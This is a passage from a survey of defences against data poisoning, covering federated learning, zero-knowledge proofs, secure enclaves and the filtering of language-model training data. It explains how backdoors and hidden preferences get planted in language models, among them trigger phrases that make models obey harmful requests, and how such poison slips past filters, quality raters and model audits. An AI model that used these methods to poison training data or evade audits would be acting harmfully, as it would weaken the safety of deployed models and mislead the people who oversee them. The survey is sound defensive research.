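$$\hat g_k=\alpha_k\sum_{n=0}^{D-1} g_n\cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2D}$$

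where $\alpha_k$ is a fixed scaling factor. A list that hardly changes from one number to the next has most of its strength at low frequencies, and a list that jumps up and down has more at high ones. The argument for using frequencies is that networks learn simple, low-frequency relationships first, and "always give this answer" is a very simple relationship.

However, with the paper's scaling, this conversion works like a rotation and leaves all distances between samples unchanged. Unless the program also discards some frequencies, it should find much the same groups without the conversion. The choice of parameters clearly matters, since recall on one dataset was 100% with parameters from the model's last layer and 28% with the corresponding ones from the first.

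The global centre helps most when a client has more poisoned samples than clean ones. On its own, a client with 60 clean samples and 140 poisoned ones would keep the larger group, deleting the clean samples and training on the poisoned ones. If most other clients have mainly clean data, the global centre will lie near the 60 clean samples, so the client can tell which group to keep.

In one test, 40% of the clients had 10% of their data poisoned, and the rest had 70% poisoned. One attacker had poisoned half of the heavily poisoned clients, and another had poisoned the other half using a different trigger and answer. Recall was 11% without the global centre and 99% with it. This worked because the centres of the mostly clean clients formed the largest of three groups. A single attacker behind all the heavily poisoned clients would probably have controlled the global centre. The method failed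 when poison outnumbered clean data on every client.

In the main tests, with 25 clients, four sets of questions and four kinds of trigger, ProtegoFed found 92 to 100% of the poisoned samples, and no attack succeeded. GraCeFul found 68 to 100% in the same tests. In one test it found 84% of the poisoned samples, but the attack succeeded 94% of the time. ProtegoFed's check took about 13 seconds, or 1% of the training time, and on data without poison it reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

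These results assume that the server and all the clients are honest. *ProtegoFed* also tested malicious clients that reported the centre of their poisoned samples. Even when 40% of the clients were malicious, the honest ones found over 99% of the poison in their own data. But the malicious clients also sent updates from training on poisoned data, and the attack succeeded 40% of the time until the server began filtering updates.

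A dishonest server would be harder to deal with, because it could send out a false global centre that makes clients keep poisoned data and delete clean data. The centres may also leak information about the samples, as model updates do, although according to the paper no centre corresponds to a real sample.

### Proving that a hidden update is short

ProtegoFed can't make a malicious client clean its data, and a server that uses secure aggregation can't examine that client's update. The server can still enforce a rule, such as a limit on the update's length, if each client proves that its hidden update obeys the rule. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

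The client first commits to each number $w$ in its update by sending

$$C(w,r)=g^{w}h^{r}$$

where $r$ is a random number and $g$ and $h$ are public. The calculation takes place in a number system where powers are easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because the server can't read $w$ and the client can't change it later. The server can also add numbers without opening the envelopes, since

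$$C(w_1,r_1)\cdot C(w_2,r_2)=C(w_1+w_2,\ r_1+r_2)$$

The random numbers replace the masks used in secure aggregation. The server learns only their total across all clients, so it can recover the sum of the updates but not any individual update.

To prove that the update's length is below a limit $B$, the client

1. commits to every number in the update;
2. proves that each number lies within a permitted range;
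3. commits to the square of each number and proves that it really is the square;
4. proves that the sum of the squares, whose commitment the server gets by multiplying the others together, is less than $B^2$.

Suppose the limit is 6 and the update is (3, 4). The sum of the squares is 9 + 16 = 25, which is less than 6² = 36. The server learns that the sum is below 36 but not that it is 25. The range check in step 2 is necessary because the numbers wrap around, as they do in secure aggregation. If they wrapped at 100, a malicious client could send 10, whose square would count as 0.

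A simple exchange shows how a proof can avoid giving away the secret. Suppose a client wants to show that it knows the number $x$ in $y=g^{x}$. It picks a random $k$ and sends $a=g^{k}$. The server replies with a random number $e$, the client answers with $s=k+ex$, and the server checks that

$$g^{s}=a\,y^{e}$$

The answer doesn't reveal $x$, because the server doesn't know $k$. A client that doesn't know $x$ could prepare a false $a$ for one value of $e$, but it can't predict which value it will get. In practice, clients calculate $e$ by applying a scrambling function to their own earlier messages, so they don't have to wait for the server. A range proof can use similar steps to show, for example, that a number has at most five binary digits and so can't be larger than 31.

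### What the proofs cost

In RoFL, the client sends a commitment for each model parameter. For a model with 262,000 parameters, a client sent 75 megabytes per round to prove that the update's length was within a limit, 72 times the size of the unprotected update. Proving that each parameter was separately within a limit took 51 megabytes.

In *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023), each client commits to its whole update with a single 256-bit number, which reduces the data it sends to prove that each parameter is within a limit. EIFFeL (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2022) has the clients share the work of checking one another. *ACORN* compares the amount of data each client sends under all three systems, ACORN, RoFL and EIFFeL, when up to 5% of clients may be malicious or drop out. Some of the figures for RoFL and EIFFeL are extrapolations.

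| Method | 100 clients, 10,000 parameters | 1,000 clients, 262,144 parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| No protection | 31 KB | 705 KB |
| Secure aggregation without checks | 45 KB | 1,030 KB |
| RoFL | over 2 MB | over 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB |
| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | 1,032 KB |
| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | 1,350 KB |

EIFFeL's data traffic grows with the square of the number of clients, which rules it out for large groups of phones. With ACORN-detect, data traffic is no longer a serious obstacle, but computation still matters. A client needs up to 80 seconds on an ordinary laptop for 250,000 parameters, and a phone would usually need longer. Even small language models have hundreds of millions of parameters, although clients that tune one may change only a small part of it.

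One version of ACORN, ACORN-detect, reveals that some client broke the rule but not which one, so the server has to discard the round, and a malicious client could keep causing this. The other version, ACORN-robust, finds the cheating client and removes its update, but Bell and colleagues proved that it protects privacy only if the server follows the protocol.

Another way to save work is to check only some of the numbers in an update. In RoFL, the server can pick them at random after the client has committed to the update. If 1% of the numbers are over the limit and the server checks 500, it will miss all of them less than 1% of the time. If only one number in 262,000 is over the limit, the server will almost always miss it. Lycklama and colleagues think an attack through so few parameters would have to be extremely sophisticated, but Bell and colleagues warn that a large change to one or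 a few parameters can corrupt a model. Checking a sample doesn't work for limits on the update's total length, because one oversized number can make the sum wrap around.

*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) uses a different random check for total length. An update that is too long can still pass, but the probability of this has a known upper limit. *Armadillo* (2025) takes about as much computation as ACORN-robust but needs a quarter to a third as many rounds of messages. Such systems still prove only that updates follow simple rules. The reason, according to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), is that stricter guarantees require more computation from the clients.

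### A valid proof from a poisoned client

A proof that an update is short doesn't show that the data behind it are true. Lycklama and colleagues tested how much an attacker could do within the length limit, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They set the limit at 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. One malicious client took part in every round, along with 29 honest clients for the digits or 39 for the photographs.

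When the attacker tried to change the label of common images, such as ordinary 7s, the attack success rate stayed below 10% because the honest clients had many such images and kept correcting the error. For rare images, few or no honest clients had similar examples to correct the error. The success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds for European-style 7s with a bar through them, and after 500 rounds for photographs of one airline's planes. Adding a small pattern to common images made them behave like rare ones, which explains why backdoor triggers work so well under a length limit.

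Clients that trained normally on poisoned data achieved at least about half the success rate of clients that manipulated their updates directly. A client that poisons only its data can follow every instruction, and all its proofs will be valid. A more ambitious proof could show that the client ran the correct training program on data it had committed to earlier. That would rule out directly manipulated updates but not poisoned data, such as a photograph of a plane labelled "truck".

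Lycklama and colleagues still recommend the limit. It stopped every attack they tried in which a single client took part in only one round, and few attackers in a large federation of phones would take part in many more rounds than that.

### Programs that can read what their operator can't

A secure enclave can run almost any check, not just those that are cheap to prove. The processor keeps the enclave's memory encrypted, so even the owner of the machine shouldn't be able to read it. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), which describes a system at Meta, explains how a client can find out what is running inside before it sends any data. This is remote attestation, and it works roughly as follows:

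1. The operator publishes the program and its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The processor measures the program that it has loaded into the enclave and signs a report with the fingerprint, using a key that comes from the chip.
3. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the two fingerprints.
4. If they match, the client encrypts its data so that only this enclave can read them.

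The enclave can also be on the client, as in CrowdGuard, where it lets clients test models they can't read. In *Precision Guided Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kumar, Mohan and Machiry (2024) run both training and a check of the resulting update in the client's enclave. The server divides the clients into groups and sends each client the average update of a group it doesn't belong to. The enclave compares the direction of the client's update with that of the average, and signals the server to discard the client's update if they differ too much. An attacker who controls the client's data can't suppress this signal.

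This method detected more than 80% of malicious updates but also wrongly flagged up to 45% of honest ones. It deals only with general damage and assumes that the server is honest. The enclave guarantees that the comparison took place but doesn't make it more accurate. Many phones and other client devices lack a suitable enclave, which is one reason Google put its enclaves at the server.

### Google's confidential federated computation

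*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which clients send encrypted data to a server whose operator doesn't have the keys. An enclave called the ledger holds the keys. Each client attaches to its data an access policy that lists the programs allowed to process the data and can limit how many times they do so. The ledger gives a key only to another enclave running a program on the list.

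*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) reports that Google first used the system for statistics, for example to find new words that people type on its Gboard keyboard. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes using the enclaves to summarise how people use generative AI. By September 2026, Google was also training Gboard's models this way, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

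Phones in the new system upload encrypted training data instead of model updates, and the enclaves do all the training. Since 2016, the defining feature of federated learning had been that training data stayed on the client's device. Google now defines federated learning by clients' control over their data, wherever the computation takes place.

For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months, and people typed as well with it as with the previous model. The new model's privacy budget, a measure of how much the model may reveal about one phone's data, was a third as large. So far the models have had at most 10 million parameters.

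Daly and colleagues designed the system for privacy and don't test it against poisoning, but it changes what an attacker can do. A phone no longer calculates its own update, so a malicious one can't enlarge or fabricate it. The enclave can limit the length of each update, which makes the proofs in RoFL and ACORN unnecessary. The attacker can still upload false data, but each phone has little influence. In the English model's first 5,000 rounds, each with 6,500 phones, no phone took part more than three times. Lycklama and colleagues' attacker controlled one client in 30. An attacker would need about 390,000 of the 11.8 million uploads to have the same share here.

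The enclaves bring all the samples together, so in principle they could run detectors such as spectral signatures on data that no person can see. Daly and colleagues don't report trying this, and it would have drawbacks. Attackers could study any rule that compares different people's data, because it would have to appear in the published program. The privacy calculation would have to include the filter, since Debenedetti and colleagues showed that filters can leak data. Engineers couldn't look at the flagged samples to see whether the filter was making mistakes. They also couldn't return to the data a year later, because the keys expire (after 30 days in one example).

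### Who the clients still have to trust

According to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, the system shifts trust from the server's operator to the hardware and to code that outsiders can audit. Eichner and colleagues describe this as dividing trust between the chip maker and everyone who writes or runs the rest of the system. They argue that clients' data stay private as long as one side is sound, so neither a faulty chip nor a dishonest operator is enough to expose the data alone.

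This is better than having to trust the operator alone. But clients worried about the operator now depend entirely on the chip, and researchers have repeatedly broken the protection such chips provide. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from enclaves using a device attached to the computer's memory. Both work because the processor encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time. Fixing this requires new hardware.

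These attacks need physical access, so guarded data centres help protect machines from outsiders, but an operator that owns the data centre can give its own staff access. Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks from their analysis because they require great skill and have no known remedy. They also excluded processor faults and leaks through signals such as timing.

Some attacks need no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed that someone with full control of a server's software could forge attestation reports on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with the enclave technology SEV-SNP. A client that accepted a forged report would send its data to an unprotected program. Google's system accepts SEV-SNP as well as Intel's equivalent, but Daly and colleagues don't say which chip generations it uses. Clients would need a software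 change to refuse reports from Milan processors.

Clients also have to trust the code. Google publishes the programs in a public log, and outsiders can compile them and compare the fingerprints. This deters secret changes only if competent people read the programs. Almost no phone owners will, so in practice they rely on independent auditors. The software that checks the attestation on the phone is part of an app, which outsiders may not be able to inspect in the same way. Phone owners therefore depend on the app's author to carry out the check.

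Attestation also doesn't stop the operator from adding a backdoor to the finished model before sending it to phones. Phones could detect this only if the enclave signed the model's fingerprint and each phone checked the model it received against that fingerprint.

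## Filtering data from strangers for language models, 2023 to 2026

Votes on a shared model, proofs about updates and secure enclaves all require contributors to run particular software. People who write web pages don't run it, so a developer who trains a language model on scraped text has to do almost all the checking. The rest is done mainly by people who handle the data before it reaches the developer, such as the maintainers of public datasets and the volunteers who edit Wikipedia.

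### Pages that change after someone has listed them

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider could get samples into a web-scale dataset. Many image collections are too large or legally too risky to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and anyone training on the collection downloads the images from those addresses. An address may no longer hold the image the maintainer saw, because domain names expire and whoever buys an expired one controls what it shows.

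In 2023, an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of several hundred million captioned images. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images from domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total. The model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. New datasets are also exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of its domains had already expired by the day it was released.

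To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests, without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way, and found none. The one suspicious domain in the older dataset belonged to a trader who showed an advertisement in place of every image.

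The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint like the one that identifies an enclave's program. The maintainer publishes the hash $H(x_i)$ of each image $x_i$ along with its address. The downloading program calculates the hash of the image $x_i'$ that it receives, and keeps the image only if

$$H(x_i')=H(x_i)$$

Requiring each image to match its hash stops the attack completely, but it also discards every image that a website has resized or recompressed for ordinary reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes. More tolerant fingerprints, which ignore small changes, would keep the resized and recompressed images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one. The maintainers of six datasets adopted hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them. A hash shows only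 that an image hasn't changed, so an image that was already poisoned when the maintainer listed it passes the check.

Wikipedia's volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on complete snapshots that the site makes twice a month. A bad edit that is live when its article is copied stays in the snapshot permanently, and the copying followed a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records, without making any edits, that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. Their estimates for 35 other languages ranged from about 1% to 25%. They consider such large shares unlikely in practice because Wikipedia blocks accounts and limits how fast anyone can edit.

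Copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a single malicious edit, because the attacker could no longer predict when each article would be copied. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot by 80%. Both measures work less well for little-read articles and smaller language editions, because bad edits survive longer there.

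Hashes and delays don't help much with Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. It has no earlier version known to be sound, no editor reviews changes, and a page may change entirely for good reasons, so the developer has to judge the text itself.

### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a modern dataset is far more text than most attackers could place. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments), including 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

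The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it before the model had learned to answer questions. They found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches a model from English to German, which they added to a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training on example questions and answers that turns a raw model into an assistant. In that test, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000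 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

Researchers don't yet know whether a backdoor planted this way in early training would survive everything a company does to a model before release. In the language-switching tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Planting more complex behaviour, such as an agent that sabotages a particular kind of task, may take more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test filters. An ordinary check for readable text would probably have caught their poisoned documents, which contained hundreds of random tokens in a row.

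As datasets grow, 250 poisoned documents become harder to find among the false alarms. But a developer who can delete flagged documents unread doesn't need a perfect detector. Suppose a detector catches a share $r$ of the poisoned documents, whichever ones they are. To have 250 left, the attacker must place

$$\frac{250}{1-r}$$

For 250 poisoned documents to get through, an attacker must submit 2,500 if the filter catches 90% of them, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. A good filter can therefore make the attack much more work, as long as the attacker can't learn to write documents that it always misses.

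### A detector that finds planted answers

Some recent detectors reach such a recall on fine-tuning data. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each sample by the change that training on it would make to the model's last layer, where the model chooses its next word. This change is a large table of numbers. Any such table is a sum of simple patterns with different strengths, called singular values. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{16}$, and calculates how evenly the strength is spread over them:

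$$p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}\sigma_l},\qquad \bar H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\log p_j$$

with $k=16$. The score $\bar H$ is close to 0 if one pattern dominates and equals 1 if all are equally strong. With only four patterns, strengths of 97, 1, 1 and 1 would give a score of 0.12, and strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would give 0.92. Poisoned samples tend to have high scores. The program looks for a gap between the low scores and the high ones and removes everything above it, or everything above 0.7 if there is no clear gap.

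The tests covered four collections of questions and four kinds of trigger, with 10% of the samples poisoned. GradSentry found every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations, and no attack succeeded afterwards. Its precision was about 95% or higher on three collections and between 54 and 58% on the fourth, WebQA. On clean data it kept 97% of the samples on average, but only 89% of WebQA. GradSentry scores each sample separately, so it doesn't rely on poison being rare, and its recall stayed at 100% when the poisoned share varied from 1 to 90%.

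The same tests included GraCeFul, the clustering method that found only 47 to 79% of the poison when ten clients each ran it on their own data. Here it ran on a single pooled collection and found 88 to 100%. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the comparison fits the view that a central operator has an advantage because it can compare more samples.

It is uncertain how well GradSentry would detect other kinds of poison, because in every attack the poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link. Zhao and colleagues attribute the high scores to a poisoned sample having to teach the model two things at once, the normal task and the link. The length of the answer could also explain them. In their formula, each token adds one simple pattern to the table. If the training loss covers only the answer, a two-token answer can have at most two patterns and a score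 of at most 0.25, while an added sentence with a link brings many more patterns. If length is the cause, the detector might flag long clean answers and miss poison that changes a short one.

Zhao and colleagues also tested GradSentry against attackers who knew the method and padded the poisoned samples with ordinary text. It still found them all, but these samples ended with the same link, so the test doesn't rule out length as the explanation. They didn't test GradSentry on the web text used in early training.

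### Samples with nothing wrong in them

A detector of this kind works only if each poisoned sample contains something out of place. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built fine-tuning data in which neither people nor programs could detect anything out of place. They instructed a language model to favour one of four subjects (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to praise it, leaving answers such as a converted temperature or a sentence put into the passive. Models trained on these answers still began to name the subject as their favourite. The effect carried over between models from different companies, for example from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

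The study tested 11 defences, including a control that removed 10% of the samples at random. One filter looked for words that were unusually common. Another used a language model to judge each sample, and its strongest version was given the attack method, the favoured subject and some examples. These filters flagged between 0.1% and 5.8% of the poisoned samples. The ordinary versions flagged about 4% and 8% of clean data, so they did no better than chance.

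The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the favoured subject after training on the filtered data. Without poison, it almost never did.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge that knew the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model rewrote every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
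| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on this very poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Compared with random removal, rewriting every answer more than halved the figure for three of the subjects but raised it from 36% to 52% for the United Kingdom. The classifier stopped only one of the four attacks, even though it had learned from labelled samples of all four, which no real defender would have. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, the detectors from 2018, made little difference.

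Draganov and colleagues found that the filters worked on older attacks. The word filter and the judge each found every sample of a backdoor with an odd trigger word. A judge told what to look for also caught every sample in four other sets, including answers that carried hidden codes. The word filter missed one of these sets completely, so even against older attacks an operator would want more than one kind of check.

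However, the main datasets were wholly poisoned, which makes the results in the table harder to apply to a filter in ordinary use. A method that looks for a minority of strange samples has no clean majority to compare them with. Removing half the samples also leaves the dataset wholly poisoned, and the attack's success followed the percentage of poison. A set with 2,000 poisoned samples and 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as a set with twice as many of each. For backdoors, Souly and colleagues had instead found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

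A stranger with a few hundred web pages therefore couldn't shift a large model's preferences this way. A realistic attacker would supply a large part of a fine-tuning dataset, for instance as a firm that sells example answers or as the publisher of a popular free collection. That narrows the threat considerably, though developers do use such collections.

Nobody knows exactly what carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn many faint associations between wording and subjects, and that a writer who favours a subject leaves traces of these associations throughout the text. Questions that gave the writer more freedom produced stronger poison, which supports this explanation. If they are right, no single sample contains enough evidence to show that it is poisoned.

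### Contributors who spy on one another

Crowdsourcing makes it easier for an attacker to poison training data, because companies often fine-tune models on conversations that users send them or have with a chatbot. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) showed that one such user can make the finished model reveal other users' questions. This attack harms the other contributors more directly than the developer, and those contributors cannot prevent it.

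Furukawa and Oprea added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 ordinary ones about mathematics, so about 2% of the data was poisoned. They queried the finished model and counted how many of the ordinary questions it repeated almost word for word. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the share was 2.4% without the attack and 8.4% with it.

They tested three programs that detect unusual text and a language model that judged each example for relevance, safety and privacy. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number that is high only if both are:

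$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best detector had a precision of 37% and a recall of 39%, which gives an F1 of 0.378. Most of the other settings detected no poison, and the language model detected 4% of it. The poisoned examples were ordinary mathematics questions and requests for such questions. The harm comes from what the model learns to do with other people's data, so a judge that reads the examples one at a time has no grounds for flagging them.

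Training the model only to produce the answers, and not to predict the questions as well, helped more than filtering did. The model repeated fewer questions, but poisoning still increased the leakage in most tests.

### Poison that passes for good data

Developers also filter for quality, usually with a small model that rates each text for good writing or educational value. This removes some poison, although it was not designed as a defence. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) mixed 1,900 clean samples with 100 poisoned ones meant to make a model answer harmful requests, then discarded the lowest-rated part. They rated the trained models' replies to 330 such requests for harmfulness, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

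The table gives the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which scored 1.28 before fine-tuning. It compares openly harmful samples with ones that Li and colleagues optimised to earn a high quality rating and still do damage.

| Share of data discarded | Openly harmful samples left | Harm score | Optimised samples left | Harm score | Harm score, clean data only |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
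| 0% | 100 | 4.64 | 100 | 3.94 | 2.74 |
| 10% | 30 | 4.28 | 100 | 3.71 | 2.92 |
| 50% | 6 | 3.20 | 100 | 3.95 | 2.45 |
| 90% | 0 | 1.69 | 91 | 4.01 | 1.73 |

Discarding a tenth of the data removed 70 of the 100 openly harmful samples, and the strictest setting removed them all. Most of the optimised samples survived the strictest setting, and their share of the training data rose from 5% to roughly 45% because the filter kept only about 200 of the original 2,000 samples. The optimised samples also scored well with two other quality raters that Li and colleagues hadn't used to design them, so keeping the choice of rater secret would offer limited protection.

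The last column shows that clean data alone also raised the harm score, from 1.28 to 2.74, so some ordinary samples weaken a model's safety training even though nobody planted them. To look for such samples, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, calculated how each sample would change a model and compared this with the changes that a set of known unsafe answers would cause. They then removed the 20% of samples that pushed the model most strongly in the same direction as the unsafe answers.

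Filtering the data this way reduced the success of an automated method for breaking safety rules by up to 22%, and worked better than having a language model judge the text. The calculation covered 939,343 samples in about an hour on eight high-end processors, which a company could easily afford. The removed samples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories, which few people would have considered dangerous.

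Reddy and colleagues didn't test the method against deliberately poisoned data. It might catch Li and colleagues' samples, because they were designed to change the model much as harmful samples do. But an attacker who expected such a filter could also optimise the samples to score as harmless. The operator also has to supply examples of the behaviour it fears, which is easy for harmful requests but hard for a secret preference for some politician or country.

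### Questioning the trained model

If the samples look harmless, the operator can still examine what the model learned from them. Draganov and colleagues tried several audits on models with a planted preference for Reagan. Asking the model about its favourite things worked best. A second model flagged a problem in every test of a poisoned model, but also in 30% of tests on a clean one. Petri, a program in which one language model interrogates another, barely distinguished the poisoned models from clean ones.

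They also built a version with a trigger, in which half the data was poisoned and models favoured Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan. The audits did much worse on this version. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to find it by chance.

A planted habit can also be hard to find even when it needs no trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make models insert a certain year, animal, place or name when writing a poem. The models did so in 39% of poems on average across all variants, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in the variant that affected them most. In other tasks, the planted word appeared less than 0.5% of the time on average. Scores on three standard tests changed by about one point. An auditor would notice the habit only by asking for many poems and looking for repeated words.

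Sun and colleagues also found that the attack was much weaker when the model learned to predict the whole text instead of only the answer. But in Furukawa and Oprea's tests, models that learned only the answers leaked fewer questions. A developer therefore has to choose this setting based on which kind of poison worries it more.

### Where a central filter is enough

A developer who filters centrally can expect to stop images that changed after the dataset listed them, most short-lived vandalism, openly harmful samples, and backdoors with odd triggers or a fixed, out-of-place answer. These include the attacks that need the least poison relative to the size of the dataset, so the filters are well worth running. The filters are weak against samples that look ordinary individually and samples that an attacker has adjusted to score well on the filter.

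The severity of that gap depends on how much data one party can supply. Phantom Transfer needs a large share of the dataset, which a developer can prevent by limiting how much it takes from any one source. The attack on crowdsourced questions needs only 1 or 2% of a small fine-tuning set, which a single persistent user could provide, and it got past every filter that Furukawa and Oprea tried. Limiting each user's contributions would probably be more effective against this attack than adding another detector, but only if the developer can tell which samples came from the same person. That requires reliable records of who supplied what, such as signatures, and these have to start with the contributors.

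## Contributors who sign their data or alter them, 2017 to 2026

An operator that knows who supplied each sample can judge all the samples from one source together rather than checking each one for poison separately. Contributors can make this possible without joining a training protocol by attaching a verifiable record to what they publish. Contributors who distrust the operator can instead alter their work so that a model learns little from it or learns the wrong thing.

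### Testing a source instead of a sample

Reject On Negative Impact, the 2008 test that trains a spam filter with and without a suspect email, has to retrain for every email. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to groups of samples with a common origin, such as a sensor, a user account or a version of a device's software. The defense requires an origin that the attacker can't forge. For example, a fraudster can misreport a card payment to the bank, but can't change which account the bank posts it to.

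The operator

1. groups the untrusted samples by source;
2. trains one model on all of them and another on all except those from one source;
3. tests both models on a trusted clean set;
4. removes the source if the model without it is more accurate;
5. repeats this for every other source.

With 1,000 samples from 12 devices, the operator makes 12 comparisons instead of 1,000. The harm is also easier to see, because 100 poisoned samples change a model much more than one does.

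Baracaldo and colleagues also designed a version for operators without a trusted set. The operator sets aside a random half of each source's samples for testing. When it examines a source, it leaves that source's samples out of both the training and test data.

A small simulation shows why an operator needs records of origin for test data as well as training data. A model had to learn that numbers above 0 usually belong to class 1 and numbers below 0 to class 0. One source added 30 false samples to 200 honest ones, which moved the model's dividing line to 2.84. Training without that source moved the line back to −0.20, close to the correct value of 0. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the test still contained the source's false labels and the better model's predictions didn't match them. Once the operator removed that source's samples from the test too, accuracy rose to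 93%, which showed how harmful the source had been. Without records of origin, the operator wouldn't know which test samples to leave out.

The main experiments tested only the version with a trusted set. They simulated devices that were either wholly honest or wholly malicious, and attackers who aimed to cause general damage. The table gives the accuracy of a two-class classifier, where guessing would score 50%.

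| Samples per device | Malicious devices | No defence | Testing each sample | Testing each source | All poison removed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| 70 | 20% | 67.6% | 72.8% | 79.2% | 93.0% |

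Testing by source helped most when the poison did serious damage. With 50 samples per device and 10% malicious devices, it left the model worse than having no defence. The rule in step 4 has no margin for chance, so a tiny difference in accuracy is enough to exclude a source, and a false alarm removes everything an honest device has contributed. In another test with the same kind of poison, the method needed 120 trusted samples to help at all and about 280 to remove nearly all the poison.

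A backdoor would pass this test because it hardly affects accuracy on clean samples. Baracaldo and colleagues also assumed that sources act independently, and left colluding attackers for future research. Someone with hundreds of accounts could spread the poisoned data so thinly across them that removing any one account makes no visible difference.

### One model for each contributor

Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, used records of who supplied each image to defend against backdoors, without trying to identify who planted them. The operator trains a separate model for each contributor, using that contributor's images and labels and everyone else's images without their labels. All the models then vote on how to label each new image.

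Suppose one of five contributors supplies stop signs with a small sticker and labels them "speed limit". Only that contributor's model learns the false label. The other four models get the same pictures without labels, so nothing teaches them to connect the sticker with speed limits. When a stop sign with a sticker appears later, they should outvote the poisoned model four to one.

The method resembles Deep Partition Aggregation, but that method divides the data by content, so 250 poisoned documents can reach up to 250 models. Here an attacker's false labels reach only one model, however many samples the attacker supplies. If each model learned only from its own contributor's data, the earlier formula would apply to malicious contributors instead of inserted samples, and a unanimous vote of five would withstand any two of them. Dawson and colleagues give up that guarantee, because the attacker's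 images are still used to train every model, but each model gets far more images to learn from.

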